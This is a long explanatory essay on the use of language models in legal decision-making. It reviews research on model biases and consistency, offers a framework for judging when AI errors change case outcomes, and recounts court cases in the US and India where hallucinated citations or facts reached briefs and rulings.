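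Some judges hope that language models can make legal interpretation more objective by showing how people ordinarily use a word. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that this method still depends on discretionary decisions. A judge has to choose a model and how to word the question, and Chen's results suggest that either choice could change the answer.

### Details that should not matter

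In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), Sierra Liu tested five models for two human biases. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see someone as more moral because another person has wronged them. The halo effect occurs when one impressive trait, such as a famous employer, influences unrelated judgments. Liu changed one detail of a story at a time and averaged up to ten valid answers from each model.

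In one story, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. The damage is not evidence of the student's character. People in an earlier study rated a victim's character 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale than that of someone who wasn't harmed. The models rated the victim higher by between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

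The halo effects were mostly weaker than in people. In a discrimination lawsuit, the models awarded employees about 1.6 to 3 times as much when the company was prestigious, compared with about 3 times in the human benchmark. Changing an expert witness's university shifted the models' rating of how likely a death sentence was by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 points in people. But the models' answers varied widely between runs, with Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

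Liu also reports that no model rated a sexual assault victim lower because she had at first consented. This offers limited reassurance, because only the two ChatGPT models rated both this victim and one who had never consented. Both models gave each woman the maximum of nine points, so the scale could not show a higher rating for the second woman.

NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and needed stronger grounds to convict, but they shared some human biases. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* identifies one of these as a bias against White defendants.

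### Why consistency is not correctness

Supporters of AI in court can point out that human judges are inconsistent too. Liu cites an experiment in which numbers rolled on rigged dice influenced the sentences given for identical facts. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) examined 112,312 US civil cases that courts had assigned to judges at random. The cases that judges cite early in their careers help predict how they will rule, so the result of a lawsuit depends partly on which judge gets it.

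Katz and Zamir found far less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced defendants in two fictional cases, and their sentences varied less than those of 123 retired judges. These results are compatible with the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, because they deliberately chose cases that had divided the judges.

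There is also evidence that models answer legal questions well. Sixteen law professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then graded answers without knowing who had written them. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that the AI answers won 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is a strong result for general questions of law, but the study did not test whether a model reads a case file correctly.

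But a consistent model can repeat a mistake. If it always treats the date on a landlord's letter as the date of posting, it will be wrong every time the landlord posted the letter too late. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on almost 90 percent of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, yet only 52.9 percent of its answers matched the court's decision, barely better than a coin toss. The court was not necessarily right in such close cases, but the gap shows that consistency is weak evidence of a correct answer.

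The study of retired judges uses their average sentence as a stand-in for the unknown correct one. The models came closer to this average than the judges did, and the study concludes that the models would therefore be closer to any plausible correct sentence, which does not follow. Suppose five judges choose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and a model always chooses 7. The judges' average is 6, so the model is 1 year away from it, while the judges are 2.4 years away on average. But if the correct sentence is 3 years, the model is off by 4 years and the judges by only 3.4 on average.

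Different models may also make the same mistakes. The three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test agreed with one another 70 to 79 percent of the time, much more often than they agreed with the courts. A court that uses one model to check another therefore cannot treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

A bias in a widely used model would also affect more people than one judge's bias. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people whether conduct in legal scenarios was reasonable, a test used in almost every area of law. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but tended to favour the government and corporations more. If many courts and agencies relied on models with this tendency, tenants with corporate landlords and people claiming benefits would face the same disadvantage in case after case.

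Some inconsistency is also desirable, because a fair hearing requires that a good argument can change the result. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. They test models on 15 appeals that divided the judges, and vary the quality and order of the arguments. A useful test of consistency has to distinguish factors that should affect the result, such as the postmark in the deposit case, from those that should not, such as the order of the arguments.

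## In which cases can an AI error change the result?

An AI error can change the result of a case if the decision depends on it and nobody catches it beforehand. The risk depends on the type of case. In a lawsuit between two large companies, the opposing lawyers have a chance to catch an invented precedent. In a request for an urgent order, the judge may have heard only one side and have an hour to decide.

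Four questions help to compare types of case:

1. How likely is an error? This depends on the tool and the task, and on how much time people have to check the output.
2. Who is in a position to notice it? That person needs to see the document, understand it and have a reason to look for mistakes.
3. How much does the result depend on the disputed point? A mistake about the deadline for an appeal can end a case, whereas a false citation for a rule that both sides accept may change nothing.
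4. Can a court or agency undo the harm? It can pay back money, but it cannot give back weeks in jail.

The answers to the first three questions combine into a single probability:

chance of a changed result = chance of an error × chance that nobody notices it × chance that the result depends on it

An error rate alone is a poor measure of the risk of a wrong decision, because the risk also depends on how often errors are missed and how often a missed error decides the case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 percent of briefs in contested lawsuits contain a false citation, that readers miss 10 percent of these, and that 10 percent of the missed citations decide the case. The chance of a changed result is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent. If only 5 percent of uncontested debt claims contain an AI error, but the court misses 80 percent of the errors and half of the missed ones decide the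 case, the chance is 2 percent, ten times as high even though errors are a quarter as common.

### How the National Center for State Courts grades AI uses

The National Center for State Courts grades uses of AI mainly by what is at stake. It developed the grades with the Thomson Reuters Institute, which belongs to a company that sells legal AI tools. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) describes four:

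- Minimal risk covers tasks such as summarising a meeting, where a person only needs to monitor the output.
- Moderate risk covers legal research and drafting an opinion, where a person must verify the citations and the quality of the text.
- High risk covers uses that may affect someone's rights, such as predicting reoffending for a bail decision. A person must review the output, revise it and make the decision.
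- Unacceptable risk covers automated decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health and housing.

Six months later, the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) raised the drafting of substantive opinions and briefs to high risk. But a National Center for State Courts web page still lists opinion drafting as moderate risk, so courts may apply different standards depending on which document they read.

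The later guide also says that AI should not assess whether a witness is credible, or write even a first draft that could improperly influence the decision. According to the R Street Institute, federal judges Allison Goddard and Xavier Rodriguez already set similar limits, using AI to search records or summarise testimony but not for bail or custody decisions.

Grading tasks by risk is a sensible start, and the EU's AI Act also classes certain uses as high-risk, but the same task can be much riskier in one case than in another. The consortium's scheme rates legal research as moderate risk because people can usually find and correct the errors. That assumption is fair when both sides have careful lawyers, but not when the defendant in a debt case never responds.

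### When the opposing lawyers are no check

Courts rely on opposing lawyers to find each other's mistakes, because those lawyers have the most to gain from exposing them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, lawyers on both sides filed invented citations.

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city in a contract dispute over legal fees. The city asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026), the city's brief cited one case that did not exist, and Withers's response cited two. The city cited three more nonexistent cases in a separate motion about fees. The court discovered the errors when it could not find the six cases. The order does not mention either side objecting to the other's citations.

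Each side had two lawyers, and all four signed filings with invented cases. Kathryn Williams, for the city, and Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had used AI without checking the results. Their local co-counsel had not checked the citations either. Judge Sharion Aycock found that Williams knew her research software was not designed to cover Mississippi law. Two months after apologising in court, Wilson filed more AI-generated citations to nonexistent law in a bankruptcy case.

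The judge's check was also incomplete. Withers's local lawyer reviewed all of his side's filings and found a fake quotation and other misrepresentations of law that the court had not listed.

Williams maintained that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. If so, the invented cases might not have changed a ruling on the merits. But they still affected the lawsuit. The judge could not decide the motion for summary judgment, cancelled the trial set for March 2026 and removed all four lawyers in June. She gave the parties 60 days to find new ones. She would dismiss Withers's case if he neither found a lawyer nor told the court he would represent himself. He risked losing his claim because of his lawyer's conduct, without any ruling on whether the city owed him money.

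### Immigration detention and asylum

An immigration detainee in the United States can file a habeas petition, which asks a federal court to decide whether the detention is lawful. Detainees in Michigan filed more than 800 such petitions between January 2025 and February 2026, and judges granted about 90 percent of those they ruled on, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Judges* (2026). A ruling on a point of law therefore often decides whether a detainee is released or receives a bond hearing.

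The people who should catch errors in these cases have little time. Michigan Public (2026) reports that neither of the state's two federal district courts had received more than five such petitions in any month between 2008 and September 2025. Detainees have no guaranteed right to a lawyer. A government lawyer in Minnesota told a judge she wished he would hold her in contempt so she could get 24 hours of sleep (Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up*). In North Carolina, an assistant US attorney said he "felt panicked" after losing a draft and had AI rewrite it. He resigned over the fabricated quotations in the result, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026).

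In one of the Michigan cases, the Justice Department cited a decision that does not exist. An immigration judge had allowed Izzeddin Daghra to leave detention on a $35,000 bond, but an automatic stay of up to 90 days suspended that order during the appeal. Daghra argued that the stay violated his right to due process. The government filed its response on 7 May 2026, according to the docket in Habeas Dockets' *Daghra v. Hinkley* (2026). It cited *Taylor v. Hott*, supposedly a 2018 ruling by the federal appeals court for the region, to argue that the court hearing his case had no power to review the bond decision.

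Chief Judge Hala Jarbou could not find the cited case. The page given belonged to a ruling on commercial arbitration, and she concluded that AI had probably produced the citation (Law & Crime's *'Nonexistent case law'*). By the time she ruled on 16 July, the stay had expired, and the government said it would release Daghra if he paid the bond. That left the court with nothing to decide, so she dismissed the petition as moot. She imposed no sanction, and the result did not depend on the false citation.

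The error could have mattered if the judge had ruled in May. The government was using *Taylor v. Hott* to challenge the court's power to hear the case. A judge who accepted that argument might have dismissed the petition without considering whether the stay was lawful. Daghra's lawyer could have appealed, but Daghra would have stayed in detention in the meantime.

A New York case with no reported link to AI shows what can happen when a court relies on a false statement by the government. According to International Business Times UK's *DOJ Admits to Federal Judge It Misrepresented ICE Authority*, the court refused in September 2025 to limit arrests at immigration courthouses, partly because of a wrong statement that the government did not correct until March 2026. The plaintiffs say that in the meantime officers continued to arrest people at their hearings and often sent them to facilities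 hundreds of miles away. Even if a corrected ruling stops further arrests, it cannot undo those already made.

Asylum claims depend especially on whether the official believes the applicant. Suppose an applicant says in her interview that soldiers came to her house in May, but an AI summary gives the month as March. When she repeats May at a later hearing, she seems to have changed her story. She is the person most likely to spot the mistake, but only if someone shows her the summary in a language she reads. If the government sends her back and she is imprisoned or killed, no appeal can undo that harm.

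An applicant's own lawyer can also introduce the error. The law firm Steptoe reports that a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026 in *LNU v. Blanche*, a case about AI-generated citations.

### Bail and sentencing

The best-documented criminal cases come from Nevada County, California. According to Santina, White and colleagues (2026) in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, prosecutors there filed six briefs with fabricated authorities or quotations in four cases between August and November 2025. The reply comes from lawyers for Kyle Kjoller, one of the defendants, so it gives one side's account. But the district attorney's office has conceded that the errors bear "all the markings" of AI hallucinations.

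Kjoller was in jail on a gun charge because he could not afford bail. His lawyers argued that this was unlawful, and the prosecution responded by citing three cases that do not exist. One of the citations led to a real case about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. The prosecution did not win the argument with the invented cases, since the appeal court later found his detention unlawful and ordered a new bail hearing. Government Technology reports that a court eventually convicted him on the firearms charges, but this does not make his detention before the trial lawful.

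Prosecutors did not report any of these errors themselves. A judge found those in one brief 20 days after filing, and defence lawyers found the rest. In the other three cases, prosecutors took 126 to 176 days from filing to withdraw or fully correct the original briefs. Their first attempts at correction left some errors in place. In one amended brief, the prosecutor replaced a fabricated citation with a real case that did not support the point, an error that is harder to detect.

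Defence lawyers may not be able to check every filing. Kjoller's petition, quoted in Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief* (2025), says the county's public defender handles most criminal cases on less than half the district attorney's budget. Lawyers from Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit, helped uncover the problem, but most defendants do not have that help.

It is still unclear how many of the errors came from AI. Madison Maxwell, who wrote five of the six briefs, has said under oath that she cannot tell which errors came from AI, her own drafting or illness, according to CalMatters. The office says an audit of 18 months of cases found no wider pattern of AI errors. The appeal court at first refused to impose sanctions, but the state's highest court told it to reconsider (Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief*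 (2026)). In August 2026 the appeal court said it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*.

In Kenosha County, Wisconsin, District Attorney Xavier Solis used AI in a response to a request to dismiss a burglary case. He did not disclose this, although local court policy required him to (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Kenosha County (Wisconsin) DA Sanctioned for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). The judge struck out the response, which also contained false citations, and dismissed the charges against two men.

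The AI error does not appear to have cost Solis the case. A defence lawyer told CBS News that the judge dismissed the charges only because there was no probable cause, meaning too little evidence to proceed. Solis also told Kenosha News that the dismissals were not a direct response to his use of AI. Prosecutors can file the charges again.

Nobody has shown that any of these invented cases led to a ruling for the prosecution. Bail is still one of the areas where an error could do the most damage, because hearings are short and the decision takes effect at once. A defendant who stays in jail may lose a job or plead guilty to get out sooner, and a successful appeal months later comes too late to prevent this.

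Judges usually have more time to check the file at sentencing. They also weigh many factors, so a single error is less likely to decide the sentence. But an invented previous conviction could add years, and an appeal court cannot give back time the person has already served.

### How an error in a police report becomes evidence

An AI error can also enter a criminal case before a lawyer writes anything. Axon, a US company that makes body cameras for police, sells Draft One, a program that uses a language model to draft police reports from the cameras' audio. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and sign it.

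Suppose an officer stops a car with two men in it and finds a gun under a seat. The passenger says, "That's mine." The software works from sound alone and attributes the words to the driver. The officer, who has made several other stops that day, does not notice the mistake and signs the report.

The prosecutor reads in the report that the driver admitted owning the gun, and charges him. At the bail hearing, the judge reads the same report and sets a high bail. The prosecutor then offers a plea bargain, and the driver's lawyer warns him that a jury will hear about his confession. Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the case may well end with a plea, before anyone has questioned the officer in court.

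If there is a trial, the rules on hearsay (statements made outside court) generally prevent the prosecution from using the report itself as proof. But the officer will probably reread it beforehand to refresh his memory. He may then testify under oath, in good faith, that the driver admitted owning the gun, and the jury would hear the software's mistake as eyewitness testimony.

The driver knows he never said those words, but a court may believe the officer over him. The recording could settle the dispute, but only if someone listens to it and compares it with the report, ideally before the driver decides whether to plead guilty.

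### Decisions made after hearing one side

In an eviction or debt case that ends by default, the court hears only from the landlord or creditor. Because of an AI error, their papers may overstate the debt or name the wrong person, and usually only court staff can catch the mistake. Such an error can easily change the result, because the court usually grants what the landlord or creditor requests.

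The defendant can ask the court to set aside a default judgment, but first has to find out about it. Some people learn of a debt judgment only when their employer starts deducting money from their wages. The court can order the creditor to repay that money, but a tenant who has already left may find that somebody else now lives in the home.

Courts also make urgent orders after hearing only one side, for example to keep a violent partner away from the family home or to freeze a bank account. The judge has little time, and the other party cannot object because they do not yet know about the request. A second hearing soon afterwards is meant to limit the damage from any error. In US federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice normally lasts no more than 14 days.

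A later hearing makes legal errors easier to correct than in a default case. But a business whose account is frozen for two weeks may be unable to pay its staff. An error can also lead the judge to refuse an order. If an AI summary leaves out a threat from a woman's statement, the judge may see no urgency, and a later hearing will not help if her partner attacks her before then.

### Family and child cases

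Disputes over children depend mostly on facts about the family, and judges have wide discretion. A false citation is therefore less likely to decide the case than a false statement about a parent. For example, an AI summary of a social worker's report might say that a father missed six visits when the report says he attended six. The father is well placed to notice the error if he sees the summary, but not if only the court sees it.

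The judge will weigh such a mistake along with many other things, so its effect on the result is often unclear. The mistake also becomes harder to correct over time. If a child has lived with the mother for a year because of a faulty temporary order, the court may reasonably treat that year as a reason against moving the child again.

### Tax and benefit claims

Tax and benefit agencies use the same software to decide many similar claims. If a program counts a yearly bonus as monthly income, it will make that error for everyone who receives one. The result depends directly on the calculation, and the official who approves it may see only the final figure.

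Claimants know their own income, but they can spot an error only if the agency's letter explains how it reached its decision. Large companies have accountants who recalculate their tax, whereas a person on disability benefits may assume that the agency is right.

When an agency wrongly withholds money, repaying it does not always undo the harm. A refund with interest may be enough for someone with savings, but someone who lost their home because the benefit stopped will not get it back when the payment arrives a year later.

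### Cases with a party who has no lawyer

Any of these cases becomes riskier when a party has no lawyer to spot a false citation or challenge the decision afterwards. Such a person may also submit documents containing AI errors. In August 2026 a California appeal court ordered a husband and wife who represented themselves to pay the other side's legal fees on appeal because they had relied on nonexistent authorities and made-up quotations (California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026)).

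The judge can make up for some of this by checking citations, as the judges in Mississippi and Michigan did. It is much harder for a judge to notice that a summary has left out a fact, because the person who knows that fact may not realise it matters.

The table below applies the four questions to each type of case. Its entries are judgements based on how the procedures work, because nobody has measured how often AI errors change the result in each type.

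| Type of case | What makes an error likely | Who could notice it | How much the result depends on it | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration detention | Many petitions and overworked lawyers | The judge, and the detainee's lawyer if there is one | Heavily, if it concerns the court's power or the legality of detention | A court can order release but cannot restore lost time |
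| Asylum | Long interviews, translation and summaries | The applicant, if someone shows them the text | Heavily, if it affects whether the official believes them | Often not, once the person has been sent back |
| Bail | Short hearings and reliance on police reports | The defence lawyer, with little time | Heavily | A new hearing can free the defendant, but a lost job may stay lost |
| Sentencing | Long files and risk scores | The defence lawyer and the judge | Varies, because judges weigh many factors | Partly, if an appeal succeeds before the sentence ends |
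| Family and child cases | Summaries of long reports | The parents, if they see the text | Often unclear, because judges have wide discretion | Less and less as the child settles |
| Eviction or debt by default | Large numbers of similar claims | Court staff, and rarely the defendant | Heavily, because the court relies on one side's papers | Money usually, a home often not |
| Urgent orders after hearing one side | Papers written in a hurry | At first only the judge | Heavily until the second hearing | Often within weeks, but not if someone has been hurt |
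| Tax and benefit claims | One wrong rule applied to many people | The claimant, if the agency explains its calculation | Heavily, because the rule sets the amount | Money yes, the effects of going without it often not |
| Any case with a party who has no lawyer | Unchecked use of chatbots | Mainly the judge | As in the same case with lawyers | Harder, because the person may not know how to appeal |

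## Have courts decided cases on invented law?

Judges in the United States and India have issued rulings that rely on invented cases. In some rulings, the judge or a staff member took the false material from an AI tool. In others, the judge signed or copied a lawyer's text without checking it. Appeal courts have set aside several of these rulings, but seldom because they found that the wrong side had won.

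### Errors made in chambers

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared using AI. On 30 June one of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a claim that the company CorMedix had misled investors while it sought approval for a treatment for catheter infections. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors in the opinion. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote in a letter that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they say they never made, contained quotations that do not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases. The lawyers did not suggest that AI was responsible, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

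Neals removed the opinion from the public docket. In October, Neals (2025) explained what had happened in his answers to Grassley's questions. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told his staff and interns this only orally. Chambers then filed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review, which includes citation-checking software and might have caught the errors.

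Neals has since put the ban in writing and says he has strengthened the review. A written ban makes clear what interns may do, but this intern was already breaking the law school's strict policy. A step that stops staff from filing an unreviewed draft would probably help more, but Neals's letter does not describe one.

In late August he issued a corrected opinion in which he again refused to dismiss the claim, according to Law360. The errors may therefore not have affected the result. But the second ruling is weak evidence of that, because a judge who has already announced a decision may be reluctant to change it.

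In the other ruling, most of the reported errors concerned facts. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. In a separate letter to him, Grassley (2025) pointed out that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and made claims that the record did not support. The order also referred to declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the case.

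The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order within three days. The new version carried the old filing date of 20 July, although he had signed it on 22 July, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. The state then asked him to address the errors and put both versions on the docket. He refused and called the mistakes clerical. Wingate (2025) disclosed only after Grassley intervened that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order from public documents in the case. As in New Jersey, chambers had filed an early draft without the usual review.

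Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases is a good check for fabricated ones, since staff would not find them in Westlaw, but it would not have caught the four missing witnesses or the wrong parties. To catch those errors, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file, and Wingate does not say in his letter whether the review includes this.

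The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* made both replies public, along with a letter about the federal courts' interim guidance on AI. In August 2026 the federal appeals court told the lawyers in the Mississippi case to prepare to argue whether another judge should take it over. A lawyer named McDuff, who defended Wingate's order, said the error was serious but that AI had not told the judge to grant the order, News From The States reports. The state's lawyer objected that Wingate had dismissed the errors as clerical and had not explained them when asked, according to the Star Herald.

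The errors went beyond names and quotations, which weakens McDuff's argument. An urgent order usually depends on evidence that someone will suffer harm without it. Four extra witnesses could make that evidence look stronger than it is, even if the judge makes the final decision himself. But Wingate kept the law blocked after his chambers had corrected the order, and neither side had asked him to lift or change the order.

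Errors like these could occur in many chambers. In a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, more than half said they used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. The survey does not show how often AI introduces errors into rulings. Judges can also report only the AI use they know about, and Neals's intern had not told him about using it.

### Orders that one party drafts

A US trial judge may announce a decision and then ask one side's lawyer to draft the proposed order. The judge may check only that the draft matches the decision, so false citations from the lawyer's earlier briefs can end up in the court's ruling.

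A Georgia court cited two nonexistent cases in an order refusing to reopen a divorce case. Nimat Shahid's husband had sued for divorce in April 2022 and given notice by publication, which usually means an announcement in a newspaper. Shahid says that she had moved to Texas after they separated and that he did not make a proper effort to find her. The court granted the divorce that July and later denied her request to reopen the case. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have written the order denying that request, since she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

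Shahid pointed out the false cases on appeal, but Lynch's brief did not address them. Of its 15 citations, 11 were to cases that did not exist or had nothing to do with the point, and it cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow.

The court's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) explains how an invented case can undermine an order even if nobody knows whether the result was right. The appeal court had no transcript of the hearing. Without one, it normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, and the person appealing loses any argument that depends on the evidence. Here, the two false cases were enough to rebut the presumption. The court could not meaningfully review the refusal to reopen the case, so it did not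 decide whether the husband had looked hard enough for his wife.

A Georgia prosecutor introduced false citations in the same way in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request and wrote most of the September 2025 order that denied it. Nine of the order's citations did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

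The state's highest court asked Leslie about these citations at a hearing in March 2026. She replied that she did not believe they had been in the version she gave the trial judge. Nine days later she admitted that she had used AI for both her briefs and the proposed order, and that she had not checked the citations. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the court suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months and told the trial court to issue a new order, which neither side's lawyers may draft.

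The court did not require a new hearing, so the trial judge could deny the request again for better reasons. It also did not rule on Payne's arguments for a new trial. She had to wait longer for an answer because of the prosecution's errors, even though the court had sided with her on the order.

A third Georgia case, *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, began with race discrimination claims by three Black former school principals. Their lawyer drafted the trial court's order. *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the appeal court as saying that the order relied on at least one hallucinated case, misquoted others, confused two kinds of legal claim and ignored binding Georgia precedent. The trial judge did not notice any of these errors.

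*Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the appeal court overturned the order and held that the school district was immune from some of the claims. The order was therefore at least partly wrong in its result as well as its citations. But the hallucinated case may not have caused the wrong result, since a lawyer can also reach one by overlooking binding precedent.

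Some Georgia judges now ask more of the lawyers who draft orders. In July 2026, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) began requiring citations to be certified in one division of the Fulton County court. The requirement covers both briefs and proposed orders, whether they come from attorneys or from people without lawyers. Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, so the new requirement will help only if signing a certificate makes them look up the cases.

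### The lawyer who drafted the order against her own client

In a California dispute over a dog, the losing side's lawyer wrote the order. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz opposed this in a declaration that cited *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 California Supreme Court ruling on emotional well-being in custody disputes. The citation belongs to a criminal case. Munoz had found *Twigg* in a blogger's Reddit article that a friend sent her. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, who represented her for free, also cited a false version of *Marriage of Teegarden* in a letter to the other side. The real *Teegarden* concerns financial support for a disabled husband.

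A court commissioner, who decides cases in place of a judge, ruled against Torres in September 2024 and told his lawyer to write the order. She included both false cases, and the commissioner signed it. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the commissioner has since become a judge.

Torres appealed, but the appeal court dismissed his case in August 2025 because he had not filed an opening brief. His side first pointed out that the two cases were invented when he tried a second time to revive the appeal. Bonar accused Torres's lawyer of incompetence and gave further publication details and an exact date for *Twigg*, all of them false. She later admitted that she may have got this information from AI, and the court fined her $5,000.

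In *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026), the California Court of Appeal readily found that the commissioner had made a legal error. A court abuses its discretion when it relies on fictional cases for a material part of its reasoning, because it is not applying real law. But the Court of Appeal upheld the order because Torres had forfeited his objection by not raising it in time. His own lawyer had put the false cases into the order and had not warned the commissioner about them.

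The appeal court could have overlooked the forfeiture, but it refused because doing so would have excused the lawyer's failure to check her citations. A strict rule also stops a lawyer from slipping an error into an order and later using it to win an appeal, though nothing suggests that Torres's lawyer did this on purpose.

The order remains in force although its only legal authorities are fictional, and Torres bears the consequences of a mistake that began with his opponent. The appeal court noted that the commissioner might have reached the same result under real law. It also recommended that California consider rules for verifying citations, especially in orders that the parties draft.

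### A judge who copied a warned-about error

A child protection case in Fresno County, California, offers better evidence that false law affected a result. A mother asked for a protective order for her young son. She alleged that his father had hit him, which the father denied. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief with two serious mistakes:

- It cited a 2005 case called *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* that does not exist. A real case with the same names, from 2004, concerns a father's request to change a custody order.
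- It claimed that abuse must make the victim reasonably fear immediate serious injury. Under California law, this fear is only one of four separate kinds of abuse. Another is causing bodily injury intentionally or recklessly, which requires no fear at all.

The mother's lawyer pointed out both mistakes before the judge ruled. The judge nevertheless copied the passages into her ruling and denied the order. She changed the mother's first name to "Mother" but kept a typing error from the brief. The mother then asked for a statement of decision, which explains the factual and legal basis of a ruling, but the judge never responded.

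In May 2026, in *H. C. v. Contreras*, the California Court of Appeal reversed a ruling that relied on a fabricated case and sent the matter to a different judge. The opposing lawyer had found the fabrication and pointed it out in time, but the judge used the case anyway. The opinion does not mention AI, so the fabrication may have come from somewhere else. The ruling still shows what can happen after a fabricated authority reaches a judge.

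The misstated statute probably did more damage than the invented case. If the father intentionally injured the boy, that alone would count as abuse, but a judge who believes that abuse always requires fear can reject the mother's request without deciding whether he did so. More than 17 months after the original ruling, the appeal court held that the errors had weakened its confidence in the result enough to justify a new decision. It did not find that any abuse had taken place.

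### Two cases from India

The Indian Supreme Court has taken a stricter view of false citations. In Andhra Pradesh, the defendants in a property dispute objected to the report of a lawyer whom the trial court had appointed to inspect the site. In August 2025 the trial judge rejected their objections, citing four rulings. The defendants found that none existed and took the case to the state's High Court.

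When the High Court asked the trial judge for an explanation, she said she had got the citations from an AI tool and used them in good faith, according to TaxGuru. In January 2026 the High Court warned about AI but upheld her order. It held that false citations do not invalidate an order if the legal reasoning is sound, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*.

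The defendants appealed again. A month later, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), two judges of the Supreme Court of India declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not merely an error in decision-making. They told the trial court not to act on the inspection report for the time being, and asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India to respond. The provisional order left open what should happen to the trial judge's ruling. Misconduct does not settle that question, because a court can discipline a judge for using false cases and still find that the right side won.

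The same two Supreme Court judges addressed the validity of such rulings in July 2026. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had lent money to a company that stopped repaying it. Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loan, so the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal to start insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed in August 2024. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a director of Essel, appealed, arguing among other things that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability to a different company.

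The appeal tribunal rejected Singh's argument in September 2025 and repeated six citations from the first ruling. In the Supreme Court of India, her lawyer pointed out that they were false. The judges checked the citations themselves and reported the results in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). Three led to no case at all. The other three led to real judgments, one of them under the wrong name, but none contained the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. Checking only whether the citations existed would have missed these three.

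The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. If so, neither side could have warned the tribunal before it ruled.

The Supreme Court cancelled both rulings and told the first tribunal to decide the bank's application again, preferably within two weeks. It said that a decision relying on even an "iota" of fake precedent is no decision in law, whether or not the fake material influenced the result.

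The court expressed no opinion about who should win. The bank might have been right, because the appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause in the guarantee itself, which it read to mean that the guarantee survived a merger with another company. That argument did not depend on any of the six citations. The bank still lost a ruling that was almost two years old because of research that, by the bank's account, the tribunal had done.

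The Indian rule applies to false material that a court treats as precedent, so it does not seem to cover invented facts. An order like Wingate's, with four witnesses who were not in the case, would not automatically be void under it, even though a false witness can affect a decision at least as much as a false citation for an undisputed point of law.

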